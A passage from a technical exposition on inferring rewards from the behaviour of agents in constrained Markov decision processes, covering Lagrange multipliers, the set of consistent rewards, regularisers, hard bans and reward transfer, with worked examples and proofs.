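The same happens in the two-state example, in which the agent earns 1 for each step in B and may spend at most 30% of its time there:

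| Price of time in B | Reward in B minus price | Optimal policy without the cap | Share of time in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | Always go | 0.474 |
| 1 | 0 | Any policy | 0 to 0.474 |
| 1.1 | −0.1 | Always wait | 0 |

The multiplier is 1, because each extra unit of time in B would add exactly 1 to the agent's reward. With this multiplier, an agent that always goes does as well as the constrained agent, although it far exceeds the cap.

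The proof of Proposition 3.4 shows that, without regularisation, L is linear in μ and can have many maximisers. The constrained solution is always one of them, but the others may break the limits or earn less than the best reward. A maximiser of L solves the constrained problem if it also satisfies every limit and exactly meets each limit whose Lagrange multiplier is positive. For such a policy L equals J, and since no feasible policy has a higher L, none has a higher J.

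*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) compares the situation to rock-paper-scissors. Against an opponent who plays all three moves equally often, every strategy has the same expected result, but only playing them equally often in return is still safe if the opponent can change strategy. Likewise, many policies tie at the right value of the multiplier, but changing the multiplier can lower L unless the policy solves the constrained problem.

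A small amount of entropy regularisation makes the optimal policy unique again, but also makes it sensitive to errors in the multiplier. With rewards of 0 and 2 and an entropy weight of 0.1, the multiplier for the 75% cap is 1.89. The unconstrained agent takes the risky action 89% of the time if the multiplier is 0.1 too low, and 52% of the time if it is 0.1 too high. With an entropy weight of 1, the same errors give 77% and 73%.

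### Learning algorithms that search for the price

Many algorithms adjust the multiplier step by step, raising it when the agent exceeds the threshold and lowering it otherwise. In Example B.4, suppose the multiplier changes by 0.1 times the excess or shortfall. Each round of risky actions then raises it by 0.025, and each round of safe actions lowers it by 0.075. Once the multiplier is close to 1, the agent repeats a cycle of three risky rounds and one safe round. It takes the risky action 75% of the time on average, but no single round shows the constrained policy.

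*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) proves that this kind of switching works in general for long-run averages. If a strictly feasible policy exists, rewards are bounded and the estimates are unbiased, an agent that keeps updating the multipliers while it acts satisfies the constraints with probability one. Its average reward falls short of the optimum by at most an amount proportional to the step size. The paper's method trains one policy that takes the current multipliers as an input. In a simulation, an agent had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four regions, and all 100 runs met all four requirements.

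Stopping the updates does not, in general, give an optimal policy. In 2019, the same four researchers had concluded from strong duality that the constrained and penalised problems were equivalent. Their later paper corrects this by explaining that two problems can have the same optimal value without having the same solutions. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* still infers from strong duality that the penalty method converges to the optimal policy. Example B.4 shows that this claim is too strong for agents without regularisation.

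### Behaviour that no single reward can single out

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues illustrate the problem with a monitoring task. An agent moves between a base and two regions. From the base it must go to one of the regions, and from a region it can stay or return to the base. It must spend at least a third of its time in each region and should otherwise spend as much time as possible at the base. Choosing between the two available actions with equal probability solves the task, since the agent then spends a third of its time in each place.

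A penalised version gives the agent a reward of 1 at the base and rewards of λ₁ and λ₂ in the two regions. If both are below 1, the agent returns to the base every second step, which leaves half of its time for the two regions, which together need two thirds. If either is above 1, the agent settles in a region and never returns to the base. If one equals 1 and the other is lower, the agent neglects the region with the lower reward. That leaves λ₁ = λ₂ = 1, which makes all three places equally good and every policy optimal.

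The limitation applies to every reward on states and actions, not only those built from the original reward and the costs. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* points out that an unconstrained problem always has a deterministic optimal policy, so the 75% policy of a capped pure maximiser can never be the only optimum of a single reward.

The post relates this to the computer scientist Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, that all goals can be expressed as maximising the expected sum of a single reward signal. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) proved the broader result that a single reward that depends only on the current step cannot express most tasks with several objectives.

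These results assume that the reward cannot depend on the past. If the state also records how much of the safety budget the agent has used, a single reward can distinguish a visit to B that fits within the budget from one that exceeds it. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) adds such a record to the state. It cites an earlier method that makes the reward minus infinity as soon as the agent violates the constraint, and replaces that infinite penalty with a bounded one.

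### What the price depends on

In the one-state example, let Δ be the reward of the risky action minus that of the safe one. The multiplier is

ξ = Δ − β log( b/(1 − b) )

if this is positive, and zero otherwise. With an entropy weight of 1, it takes the following values:

| Reward difference Δ | Cap b | Risky action without the cap | Risky action with the cap | Multiplier ξ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
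| 1 | 75% | 73% | 73% | 0 |
| 2 | 75% | 88% | 75% | 0.90 |
| 5 | 75% | 99% | 75% | 3.90 |
| 2 | 60% | 88% | 60% | 1.59 |
| 2 | 90% | 88% | 88% | 0 |

The Lagrange multiplier also depends on the transition law. Suppose the agent in the two-state example earns 1 each time it tries to go from A to B, and nothing for being in B. Each unit of time spent trying leads to 0.9 units in B, so without regularisation the multiplier on time in B is 1/0.9, or about 1.11. If half of all attempts fail and leave the agent in A, each unit leads to only 0.45 units in B and the multiplier doubles to about 2.22, although the reward, the safety cost and the threshold are unchanged.

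The Lagrange multiplier can depend on the starting distribution. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* describes an agent that starts either in a left state, where moving right earns a reward but uses up a safety allowance, or in a right state, where the agent adds to the allowance. The allowance is shared across all runs. If the agent starts on the left less than half the time, it can always move right, and the multiplier is zero. If it starts there more than half the time, the constraint is active and the multiplier is 1.

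A designer who replaces a constraint with a fixed penalty needs to know the reward and the dynamics to set the penalty correctly. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example in which the effect of a penalty depends on both, although the constraint itself depends on neither.

Several multipliers can be correct for the same problem. If one rule limits the risky action to 75% and another requires the safe action at least 25% of the time, the two rules are the same constraint, and any two non-negative multipliers that add up to 0.90 are correct. Without regularisation, the multiplier can be ambiguous even with a single constraint. If the cap on time in B equals the share of time that an agent that always goes spends there, that policy is optimal for every multiplier from 0 to 1. With entropy regularisation and strict feasibility, the multipliers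 are unique as long as no combination of the active constraints' cost functions amounts to potential shaping. *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023) guarantees a unique policy and multiplier by regularising the multiplier as well, which selects one multiplier by convention.

### Reward minus price times cost

In the one-state example, an observer who ignores the cap infers a difference of 1.10, which is the difference in r − Ψξ, the reward minus the price times the cost. The reward difference could be 2 with a price of 0.90, 5 with a price of 3.90, or 1.10 with a price of zero. The agent takes the risky action 75% of the time in all three cases, so an observer can infer r − Ψξ from its behaviour, but not r and Ψξ separately.

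Conversely, *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints* (2019) proves that a policy that is optimal with a positive penalty is also optimal under a constraint whose threshold equals the cost the policy incurs. Otherwise, some other policy would achieve a better objective at no higher cost, and it would also do better in the penalised problem. An agent whose own aversion to the risky action is worth 0.90 each time therefore behaves exactly like an agent that lacks this aversion but obeys the cap. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes more generally that various combinations of rewards and constraints can explain the same demonstrations.

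Knowing the safety costs and thresholds only partly helps the observer separate the reward from the penalty. If a constraint is slack, its multiplier is zero, so there is no penalty to separate out. If it is active, the observer knows only that the multiplier is not negative, so in the one-state example the reward difference is at least 1.10.

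## Computing the set of rewards consistent with the policy

The lower bound of 1.10 in the one-state example is a special case of Theorem 4.5 in Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's 2023 paper, which covers any CMDP with finitely many states and actions. The theorem describes the consistent set, which is the set of all reward functions for which the observed policy is optimal. The observer can compute it from the occupancy measure μ, the transition law, the discount factor, the safety limits and the regularisation.

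### Subgradients and the normal cone

The agent maximises r·μ − f(μ) over the feasible set F, where r·μ = Σ r(s,a) μ(s,a). If f is smooth and the agent can shift its behaviour in either direction, it stops where a small shift would add as much to the penalty f as to the reward, so the slope of f gives information about the reward. But f may have kinks, where it has no single slope, and the boundary of F may stop the agent where going further would still increase r·μ − f(μ).

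Subgradients take care of the kinks. A vector g, with one number for each state-action pair, is a subgradient of f at μ if

f(μ′) ≥ f(μ) + g·(μ′ − μ) for every μ′ in the domain of f.

The right-hand side is a linear function that equals f at μ and never exceeds it elsewhere. Where f is smooth, its only subgradient is the gradient. At a kink, f has many subgradients. For example, every slope from −1 to 1 is a subgradient of |x| at x = 0. Without regularisation, f is zero everywhere, so its only subgradient is zero.

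When f comes from a smooth penalty Ω on the action probabilities, its gradient is

g(s,a) = Ω(π(·|s)) + Ω′(a) − Σ π(a′|s) Ω′(a′),

where Ω′(a) is the derivative of Ω with respect to the probability of action a in state s, and the sum runs over all actions a′. For entropy regularisation this simplifies to g(s,a) = β log π(a|s), the first term of the baseline formula for an agent without constraints.

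The normal cone takes care of the boundary. At μ, it contains every vector h with

h·(μ′ − μ) ≤ 0 for every μ′ in F.

Adding such an h to the reward changes the observed policy's total by h·μ, and no feasible policy's total increases by more. So if the observed policy was optimal before, it still is.

### The theorem and what the cone contains

According to Theorem 4.5, μ is optimal for r exactly when r is the sum of a subgradient of f at μ and an element of the normal cone of F at μ. The theorem also gives the cone explicitly, so that the consistent rewards are those of the form

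r(s,a) = g(s,a) + η(s) − γ E[η(s′)] + Σᵢ ξᵢ Ψᵢ(s,a) − λ(s,a).

Here g is a subgradient and η is any function of the state, so the next two terms are potential shaping. All ξᵢ and λ(s,a) are non-negative. Each ξᵢ is zero if safety limit i is slack, and each λ(s,a) is zero if the agent uses the pair (s,a).

Potential shaping belongs to the cone because it changes every policy's total reward by the same amount. The safety costs also belong to it, even though adding ξᵢΨᵢ to the reward encourages the agent to do what limit i restricts. If the limit is active, the observed policy already incurs the full allowed cost bᵢ, so no other feasible policy can gain more from this term. The last term lowers the reward of actions the agent never takes, which leaves the observed policy's total unchanged and cannot raise any other policy's total.

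The numbers ξᵢ are the Lagrange multipliers from the previous section. The observer doesn't know their values, so the set has to allow for every possible value.

### Proof

One direction takes two lines. Suppose r = g + h, with g a subgradient at μ and h in the normal cone. For any μ′ in F,

r·(μ′ − μ) = g·(μ′ − μ) + h·(μ′ − μ) ≤ f(μ′) − f(μ) + 0.

Rearranging gives r·μ′ − f(μ′) ≤ r·μ − f(μ), so no feasible policy does better than the observed one.

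For the other direction, suppose μ is optimal for r, and let D(μ′) be the amount by which μ′ falls short of it:

D(μ′) = [r·μ − f(μ)] − [r·μ′ − f(μ′)].

D is convex, it is zero at μ, and it is never negative on F. Outside F it may be negative, because the agent might gain by breaking a limit. Now picture D as a height above the space of occupancy measures. The points above the graph of D form a convex set. The points that lie over F at height zero or below form another, and the two do not overlap. Some flat surface therefore separates them, and it passes through height zero at μ. Unless this surface is vertical, it is the graph of a linear function, which we can write as −h·(μ′ − μ). Since it lies below D and above the second set,

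D(μ′) ≥ −h·(μ′ − μ) for every μ′ in the domain of f, and

−h·(μ′ − μ) ≥ 0 for every μ′ in F.

The second inequality means that h is in the normal cone. Substituting the definition of D into the first inequality gives f(μ′) ≥ f(μ) + (r − h)·(μ′ − μ), so r − h is a subgradient of f at μ. Therefore r is the sum of a subgradient and an element of the normal cone, as the theorem requires.

The vertical case needs an extra assumption. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour handle it with the Moreau–Rockafellar theorem, which gives conditions under which every subgradient of a sum of two convex functions is the sum of one subgradient from each. Because F has flat faces, it is enough that F contains a point in the interior of the domain of f, a condition that hard bans can violate.

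It remains to show that the normal cone has the three parts listed above. Let d = μ′ − μ be a move from the observed occupancy measure to another feasible one. Both satisfy the flow equations, so the starting distribution cancels and

Σₐ d(s,a) = γ Σ P(s|s⁻,a⁻) d(s⁻,a⁻) for every state s.

If limit i is active, the move must not raise its cost, so Ψᵢ·d ≤ 0. If the agent never uses a state-action pair, that pair's share cannot fall, so d(s,a) ≥ 0. Slack limits place no condition on d, because a small enough move cannot break them. Conversely, if d meets these conditions, the agent can move some distance along it without leaving F.

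The normal cone therefore contains exactly those h for which these conditions imply h·d ≤ 0. By Farkas' lemma, a set of linear conditions implies another linear inequality only if we can derive that inequality by adding multiples of the conditions. Multiples of inequalities must be non-negative, while multiples of equations may have either sign. Multiplying the flow equation for each state s by a number η(s) and adding the results gives the potential shaping terms. The active safety limits contribute ξᵢΨᵢ, and the unused pairs contribute −λ(s,a).

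### The consistent sets in the two examples

In the one-state example with β = 1, the action probabilities are 0.25 and 0.75, and their logarithms are −1.39 and −0.29. Shaping adds the same constant c to both rewards, and the cap adds ξ to the reward of the risky action. The consistent rewards are therefore

r(safe) = −1.39 + c and r(risky) = −0.29 + c + ξ, with ξ ≥ 0.

Without the cap, the difference is 1.10, so the consistent reward pairs form a line in the plane of reward pairs. The cap changes the difference to 1.10 + ξ, so the consistent pairs fill the half-plane on one side of that line. The true rewards of 0 and 2 correspond to c = 1.39 and ξ = 0.90, so they lie inside the half-plane but not on the line.

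For the two-state example, let the rewards be x for waiting in A, y for going to B and z for returning from B. The agent has no regularisation and goes with probability 0.476, which uses up its cap of 0.3 on the share of time in B. It uses all three state-action pairs, so λ is zero and the theorem requires

x = 0.1 η(A)

y = η(A) − 0.9 η(B)

z = η(B) − 0.9 η(A) + ξ.

Adding 0.9 times the third equation to the second eliminates η(B) and gives

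y + 0.9z = 1.9x + 0.9ξ.

A trip to B and back takes two steps and is worth y + 0.9z at departure. Waiting for two steps is worth x + 0.9x = 1.9x. An observer who ignores the cap sets ξ to zero and gets y + 0.9z = 1.9x, so the agent appears indifferent between travelling and waiting. An observer who accounts for the cap can conclude only that y + 0.9z ≥ 1.9x, because the agent may be indifferent or may strongly prefer to travel but be limited by the cap. In the earlier version of this example, the agent earns 1 for each step in B and nothing elsewhere, so a trip is worth 0.9 and waiting is worth nothing. The observer who ignores the cap rules out this reward, although it is the true one.

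The consistent set changes with the policy and the cap as follows.

| Behaviour in A | Cap on time in B | Consistent rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Always wait | None | y + 0.9z ≤ 1.9x |
| Go with probability 0.476 | None | y + 0.9z = 1.9x |
| Go with probability 0.476 | 0.4 (slack) | y + 0.9z = 1.9x |
| Go with probability 0.476 | 0.3 (active) | y + 0.9z ≥ 1.9x |
| Always go | None | y + 0.9z ≥ 1.9x |

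The last two rows are the same. Whether the agent goes as often as the cap allows or always goes when there is no cap, the observer learns which option the agent prefers but not how strongly.

With entropy regularisation at β = 1, the same behaviour under the same cap gives y + 0.9z ≥ 1.9x + 0.49. The extra 0.49 appears because the agent values randomising and has no choice of action in B. Travelling must therefore give somewhat more reward than waiting for the agent to travel this often.

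Potential shaping makes these sets look larger than they are. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) removes the shaping by projecting each reward onto the directions in which occupancy measures can differ. The two-state example has only one such direction, in which waiting falls by 1.9 units as going rises by 1 unit and time in B rises by 0.9. The three rewards then reduce to a single number, y + 0.9z − 1.9x. Without regularisation, an observer who ignores the cap infers that this number is zero, while one who knows about the cap infers only that it is at least zero.

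### How much information one constraint removes

When a constraint is active, the policy no longer determines the strength of one particular preference, but it still determines the others. Suppose a cap of 75% applies to two risky actions together, and an entropy-regularised agent with β = 1 takes the safe action 25% of the time, the first risky action 50% and the second 25%. The cap adds the same ξ to both risky rewards, so their difference is still exactly log 2, or about 0.69. The comparisons with the safe action give only lower bounds. The first risky action is worth at least 0.69 more than the safe one, and the second is worth at least as much as the safe one. Both differences exceed their lower bounds by the same amount, ξ.

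In general, each active constraint turns one equation into an inequality if its cost is independent of the other active costs and of potential shaping. With 10 states and 4 actions, an unconstrained entropy-regularised policy gives 30 equations for the 40 rewards. Two such constraints would leave 28 equations and 2 inequalities.

The same holds for tasks with a fixed number of steps T, in which the policy and the reward may change from step to step. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the unconstrained set for these tasks in closed form. With n states, the shaping function has nT free values, one for each state at each step. A limit on the total cost over all steps would add one more unknown, since the same multiplier applies at every step.

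### Testing a given reward

To test whether a particular reward r is consistent, the observer looks for numbers η, ξ and λ that satisfy the formula in Theorem 4.5. If f is smooth at μ, g is known and this is a linear feasibility problem, which standard software can solve:

- for every pair that the agent uses, r(s,a) = g(s,a) + η(s) − γ E[η(s′)] + Σᵢ ξᵢ Ψᵢ(s,a);
- for every unused pair, the same with ≤ in place of the equals sign;
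- ξᵢ ≥ 0 for every active limit, and ξᵢ = 0 for every slack one.

The unknowns are one number for each state and one for each active limit. The λ terms have disappeared into the inequalities.

For the unregularised agent in the two-state example with the active cap of 0.3, the rewards x = 1, y = 2 and z = 1 give η(A) = 10 from the first equation, η(B) = 8.89 from the second and ξ = 1.11 from the third. Since ξ is positive, the reward is consistent with the policy. If going earns 0 instead of 2, η(B) rises to 11.11 and ξ would have to be −1.11, so the reward is not consistent. The observed policy is suboptimal under these rewards because it earns 0.667 in total, 0.367 from waiting and 0.3 in B, whereas always waiting earns 1.

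A second version of the test does not require a list of active limits and unused pairs. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, use it for agents without constraints or regularisation. Extending their conditions to safety limits, the observer looks for a function v of the state and multipliers ξᵢ ≥ 0 such that

v(s) − γ E[v(s′)] + Σᵢ ξᵢ Ψᵢ(s,a) ≥ r(s,a) for every state and action, and

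(1 − γ) Σ ν₀(s) v(s) + Σᵢ ξᵢ bᵢ = r·μ.

The inequalities make the left-hand side of the second line an upper bound on what any feasible policy can earn. This follows from weighting each inequality by the share that the policy gives to that pair and adding them up. The equation requires the observed policy to reach the bound, which it can do only if the inequality is exact for every pair the agent uses and every slack limit has a multiplier of zero. These two conditions therefore don't need to be imposed separately. For a smooth regularisation, r − g replaces r throughout.

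Both versions can test a single reward and also describe the whole set of consistent rewards. For instance, an observer can minimise the difference between two actions' rewards under the same linear conditions, which gives the tightest lower bound on that difference that the behaviour supports. Restricting the search to a reward class with linear bounds only adds more linear conditions. Kim and colleagues relax the equation to allow for suboptimal demonstrators.

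The method also requires the rewards to be non-negative and add up to one, because an unregularised agent behaves the same when all its rewards double. This normalisation would be a mistake with entropy regularisation, where doubling the rewards makes an unconstrained agent choose better actions more often. It also doesn't exclude all uninformative rewards, since a reward that is equal for all state-action pairs can still meet both requirements.

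### When an active constraint changes nothing

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour write that identifiability up to potential shaping is lost whenever an inequality constraint is active. An exception occurs when the safety cost is itself a shaping term. Suppose the cost in the two-state example is 0.9 when the agent leaves A and −1 at the next step, in B. With γ = 0.9 these cancel after discounting, so the expected discounted cost is zero for every policy. If the threshold is also zero, the constraint is active under every policy but never restricts the agent. Adding multiples of this cost to the reward is potential shaping, which the consistent set already allows.

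An active limit also adds no rewards to the consistent set if the agent would not exceed the limit without it. For example, an unregularised agent that always goes to B spends 47.4% of its time there. A cap at exactly that level is active, but the consistent set is y + 0.9z ≥ 1.9x with or without it, because the term for the unused action, waiting, already allows every change that the cap would allow.

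Two active limits can also remove more information together than either does alone. If one rule caps the risky action at 75% of the time and another requires it at least 75% of the time, the agent has no choice left. The cost functions of the two rules point in opposite directions, so the observer can raise or lower the risky action's reward by any amount, and every reward is consistent with the behaviour.

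### The choice of regulariser

An observed policy reveals less about the strength of a preference when a safety limit is active or when the agent leaves an action unused. Whether the agent leaves actions unused depends on the regulariser. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's Example 4.8 has a single state, no safety limits and rewards of 0 and 2. With entropy regularisation, the baseline formula recovers the difference of 2 exactly.

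We now replace the entropy term with half the sum of the squared probabilities, f(μ) = ½ Σ μ(a)². This penalty also favours mixing, but its slope stays finite. If the agent takes the second action with probability q, the slope of its objective is 2 + (1 − q) − q = 3 − 2q. The slope is still 1 at q = 1, so the agent always takes the second action. The observer can conclude only that the reward difference is at least 1, even though there are no safety limits.

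| Regularisation | 75% risky, no cap | 75% risky, cap active | Always risky, no cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | At least 0 | At least 0 |
| Half the sum of squares | 0.5 | At least 0.5 | At least 1 |
| Entropy, β = 1 | 1.10 | At least 1.10 | Cannot occur |

The entries give the inferred difference between the risky and the safe action's rewards. With entropy regularisation, the last case cannot occur because the slope of the penalty becomes infinite as a probability approaches zero, so the agent takes every action with some probability, however bad the action is. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that any regulariser with this infinite slope keeps every state-action pair in use under their feasibility assumption, so λ is zero and only active safety limits cause a loss beyond shaping. Sparse Tsallis entropy, which lets agents drop clearly inferior actions altogether, and the sum of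 squares both lack this property.

The regulariser also affects the result when the agent takes every action, as the first column shows. Relative entropy penalises the agent for departing from a reference policy π₀, such as an old habit, and its gradient is β log(π(a|s)/π₀(a|s)). If the agent used to take the risky action half the time and now takes it 75% of the time without a cap, the difference is 1.10 at β = 1. If it already took the risky action 75% of the time, the difference is zero. If it used to take the risky action 90% of the time, the difference is −1.10, and the agent prefers the safe action.

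A kink in the penalty can leave a range of rewards consistent with the policy, even when no limit applies and the agent uses every action. Suppose the penalty is the distance between the probability of the risky action and 0.75. The agent then chooses 75% for every reward difference between −1 and 1, because moving away from 75% would add at least as much penalty as reward. With an active cap at 75%, the upper bound disappears and any difference from −1 upwards is consistent.

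An observer cannot tell from a single observed policy which regulariser is correct. If the agent uses every state-action pair, each of these regularisers has a subgradient at μ, and the policy is optimal when that subgradient is the reward. The observer needs to justify the choice of regulariser another way.

### Rewards that depend on the next state

A reward r̄(s,a,s′) may also depend on the next state s′, as when a courier is paid only if the package arrives. The agent's expected total reward depends only on the average over possible next states, r(s,a) = E[r̄(s,a,s′)]. To test r̄, the observer therefore computes this average and applies the test above to it.

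The consistent set is therefore much larger. With n states and m actions, r̄ consists of n²m numbers, but only nm averages affect the agent's behaviour, which leaves nm(n − 1) further degrees of freedom. With 10 states and 4 actions, that is 360 out of 400. If an action succeeds half the time, rewards of 4 for success and 0 for failure have the same average as rewards of −6 for success and 10 for failure, so an observer cannot tell from any policy whether the agent wants to succeed or fail. If every action has only one possible outcome, the extra freedom is only in the rewards for transitions that never happen.

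This ambiguity is separate from the one that safety limits cause. The limits widen the set of average rewards consistent with the policy, but they don't change how reward can be redistributed among next states for a given average.

### Hard bans

A tight cap on how often the agent may take an action reveals little about that action's reward. Suppose an entropy-regularised agent with β = 1 chooses between a risky and a safe action, and takes the risky one with probability b, the most the cap allows. The risky action's reward minus the safe action's is then at least log(b/(1 − b)), which rules out few rewards when b is small.

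| Cap on the risky action | Lower bound on the reward difference |
|---|---|
| 75% | 1.10 |
| 50% | 0 |
| 10% | −2.20 |
| 1% | −4.60 |
| 0.1% | −6.91 |

As the cap approaches zero, the bound falls without limit. Under an outright ban there is no bound, because the agent never takes the action, whether or not it would do so if allowed.

Without regularisation, the formula in Theorem 4.5 gives this result directly. A ban is an active limit whose cost is 1 for the banned action, so the observer can raise that action's reward by any amount ξ. The action is also unused, so the observer can lower its reward by any amount λ. If the agent is free to take an action but never does, the observer can only lower its reward, and the behaviour shows that the action is no better than the alternatives. An observer who mistakes a ban for a free choice would therefore conclude, without grounds, that the agent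 does not want to take the banned action.

With entropy regularisation, the formula fails when the policy gives an action probability zero in a state it visits. The slope of the penalty is infinite there, so f has no subgradient. The agent has an optimal policy under the ban for every reward, and many rewards lead to the same policy, but the formula would give an empty set, wrongly implying that no reward could explain the behaviour.

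The remedy is to remove from the decision problem every state-action pair that no permitted policy can use. For each pair, the observer maximises μ(s,a) over F, which is a linear program, and deletes the pair if the maximum is zero. The deleted pairs may include actions that the rule does not name. For example, if a state is forbidden, every action that could lead to it is also deleted, because any chance of entering the state would break a limit of zero. Averaging policies that each use a different remaining pair produces a permitted policy that uses them all, so the theorem applies to the reduced problem. The rewards of the deleted pairs can take any value.

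Suppose an entropy-regularised agent with β = 1 has three actions in a single state, one of them banned, and chooses the other two 60% and 40% of the time. The rewards of the two permitted actions differ by log 1.5, or about 0.41, and the banned action's reward is unknown. In the two-state example, a ban on B also rules out going there, so the agent can only wait, and every combination of x, y and z is consistent with the policy.

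An agent may also never reach some state-action pairs even when no action is banned. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) proved that behaviour without safety limits determines an entropy-regularised agent's reward up to potential shaping and arbitrary changes on the pairs that the agent never reaches. If the observer also knew what the agent would do in the unreached states, potential shaping would be the only remaining ambiguity. Such knowledge doesn't help with a banned action, because the ban sets the action's probability to zero whatever the reward.

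Hard bans also show that Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023) state their assumption too weakly. They require F to have a non-empty relative interior, meaning its interior within the smallest line, plane or higher-dimensional flat space that contains it. The relative interior of a line segment, for instance, is the segment without its ends. But every non-empty convex set in finite dimensions has a non-empty relative interior, even a single point. Read literally, the assumption requires only that some policy satisfies the limits. A hard ban meets this requirement, but the formula still fails under entropy regularisation.

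The paper's proofs use a stronger condition. One starts from an occupancy measure in which every entry is positive, and another also needs every safety cost to be strictly below its threshold. The assumption should therefore be read as strict feasibility with every state-action pair usable. According to a footnote in the paper, Theorem 4.5 itself only requires F to contain a point in the relative interior of the domain of f. For entropy regularisation, this holds if some permitted policy uses every pair, even if no policy keeps every safety cost strictly below its threshold. The theorem therefore covers the refundable deposit and the rule that fixes the risky action at exactly 75%, although neither is strictly feasible.

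## Reusing an inferred reward under other constraints or dynamics

Lucas's argument for inferring people's aims, and not just describing their behaviour, also applies when an agent's environment changes. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) points out that even a small change, such as noisier transitions, can make a learned policy unusable because there is no straightforward way to revise it. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) therefore use an inferred reward to predict how an expert would act in circumstances that nobody has observed. For a constrained agent, these circumstances include a looser cap, a stricter one or none at all.

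Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023) define when reward inference generalises to a set of new transition laws and safety thresholds, with the safety costs unchanged. It generalises if all rewards in the observer's class that are consistent with the policy under the original transition law P₀ and thresholds b₀ share the same optimal occupancy measures under every new law and every new threshold in the set. If the class also contains the true reward, each of these consistent rewards correctly predicts the expert's behaviour under the new conditions.

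### Changing the cap

In the one-state example with a 75% cap and an entropy weight of 1, the behaviour is consistent with any reward difference of at least 1.10. The true difference is 2. The table shows the share of risky actions that three of the consistent differences would produce under other caps.

| New cap | Difference of 1.10 | Difference of 2 (true) | Difference of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
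| 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 80% | 75% | 80% | 80% |
| 90% | 75% | 88% | 90% |
| None | 75% | 88% | 99% |

An observer who ignores the cap infers a reward difference of 1.10 and predicts that the agent will behave the same after the cap is removed. Another observer accounts for the cap but arbitrarily picks one of the differences consistent with the observed behaviour, such as 5, and predicts that the agent will then take the risky action over 99% of the time. Both predictions are wrong, although both rewards fit the observed behaviour perfectly.

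In the two-state example without regularisation, an observer who ignores the 30% cap on time in B concludes that the agent is indifferent, and so cannot predict that it would always go if the cap were removed. An observer who accounts for the cap finds that always going would then be optimal under every consistent reward. This is still a failure under the definition, because one of these rewards makes the agent indifferent, and under that reward every other policy is optimal too. But a designer who trains an agent to always go gets an optimal policy whichever of these rewards is the true one.

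### Changing the transition law

Potential shaping doesn't matter while the transition law stays the same, but it can matter a lot when the law changes. Suppose the agent in the two-state example has no cap and earns 0.4 for each step it waits in A, nothing for going and 1 for each step in B. Shaping with η(A) = 0 and η(B) = −1 changes these rewards to 0.4 for waiting, 0.9 for going and nothing in B. Under both rewards, the discounted total is 4 for always waiting and 4.74 for always going, so the agent goes.

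Now suppose that half of all attempts to go fail and leave the agent in A. Always going is then worth 3.10 under the original reward and 6.21 under the shaped one, while always waiting is still worth 4. An agent with the original reward would therefore wait, while one with the shaped reward would keep trying to go. Terms that cancelled under the old transition law no longer cancel, because the shaping term contains the expected value of η at the next state, which depends on that law.

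Theorem 4.12 in Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's 2023 paper gives the exact condition for avoiding such errors. For any neighbourhood of P₀, however small, inference generalises to all transition laws in that neighbourhood and to all thresholds if and only if every consistent reward in the class equals the true reward plus a constant. The theorem assumes that the class contains the true reward, that strict feasibility holds, and that the regulariser is strictly convex, with a slope that becomes infinite when a state-action pair's share approaches zero, as with entropy regularisation.

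If the reward class is unrestricted, the condition fails whenever there is more than one state, because rewards in the consistent set can then differ by any potential shaping, not just by a constant. This is true even if no safety limit is active.

### Why only a constant may remain

One direction of the proof is immediate, because rewards that differ only by a constant agree under any law and any threshold.

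For the other direction, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour first relax the thresholds until no policy's costs can reach them. They also check that strict feasibility still holds after a small change in the transition law. They take an occupancy measure with only positive entries and every cost below its threshold, and project it onto the solutions of the new law's flow equations. The projection changes continuously with the law, so if the change is small enough, the entries stay positive and the costs stay below their thresholds.

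When no limit is active, the rewards that lead to the true agent's behaviour under a law P are exactly the true reward plus potential shaping under P. A reward that transfers to every nearby law must therefore differ from the true one by a term that is potential shaping under all of them. To show that this term is constant, it is enough to find two nearby laws whose shaping terms have only constants in common.

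The paper first constructs two such laws without requiring them to be near P₀. Number the states from 1 to n and consider two actions. Under the first law, action 1 stays in the current state and action 2 moves to the next one, or stays if there is none. Under the second law, the actions swap roles. Suppose the same change of reward is potential shaping under both laws, with function η under the first and ζ under the second. Then for every state s,

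η(s) − γ η(s) = ζ(s) − γ ζ(s+1) for action 1, and

η(s) − γ η(s+1) = ζ(s) − γ ζ(s) for action 2,

where s+1 means s itself for the last state. Let d = η − ζ. Adding the two equations and rearranging gives

d(s) = γ [ d(s) + d(s+1) ] / 2.

The largest absolute value of d is therefore at most γ times itself, so d is zero and η equals ζ. The first equation then gives η(s) = η(s+1), so η is the same in every state and the change in reward is a constant. More actions would only add equations for the change to satisfy.

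Mixing P₀ with a small share τ of each of these laws gives two laws near P₀. The two mixtures can have non-constant shaping terms in common only if τ is a zero of a certain polynomial. This polynomial is nonzero at τ = 1, so it has finitely many zeros, and τ can be made arbitrarily small while avoiding them. For such τ, only rewards that differ from the true one by a constant transfer to both mixtures.

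### Tighter limits and small changes

The proof relaxes the thresholds until none binds, so it does not establish what an observer needs to know if the thresholds will only become tighter. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour expect the result to hold for an unrestricted reward class even if the thresholds change only slightly in either direction, but they leave proving this to future work.

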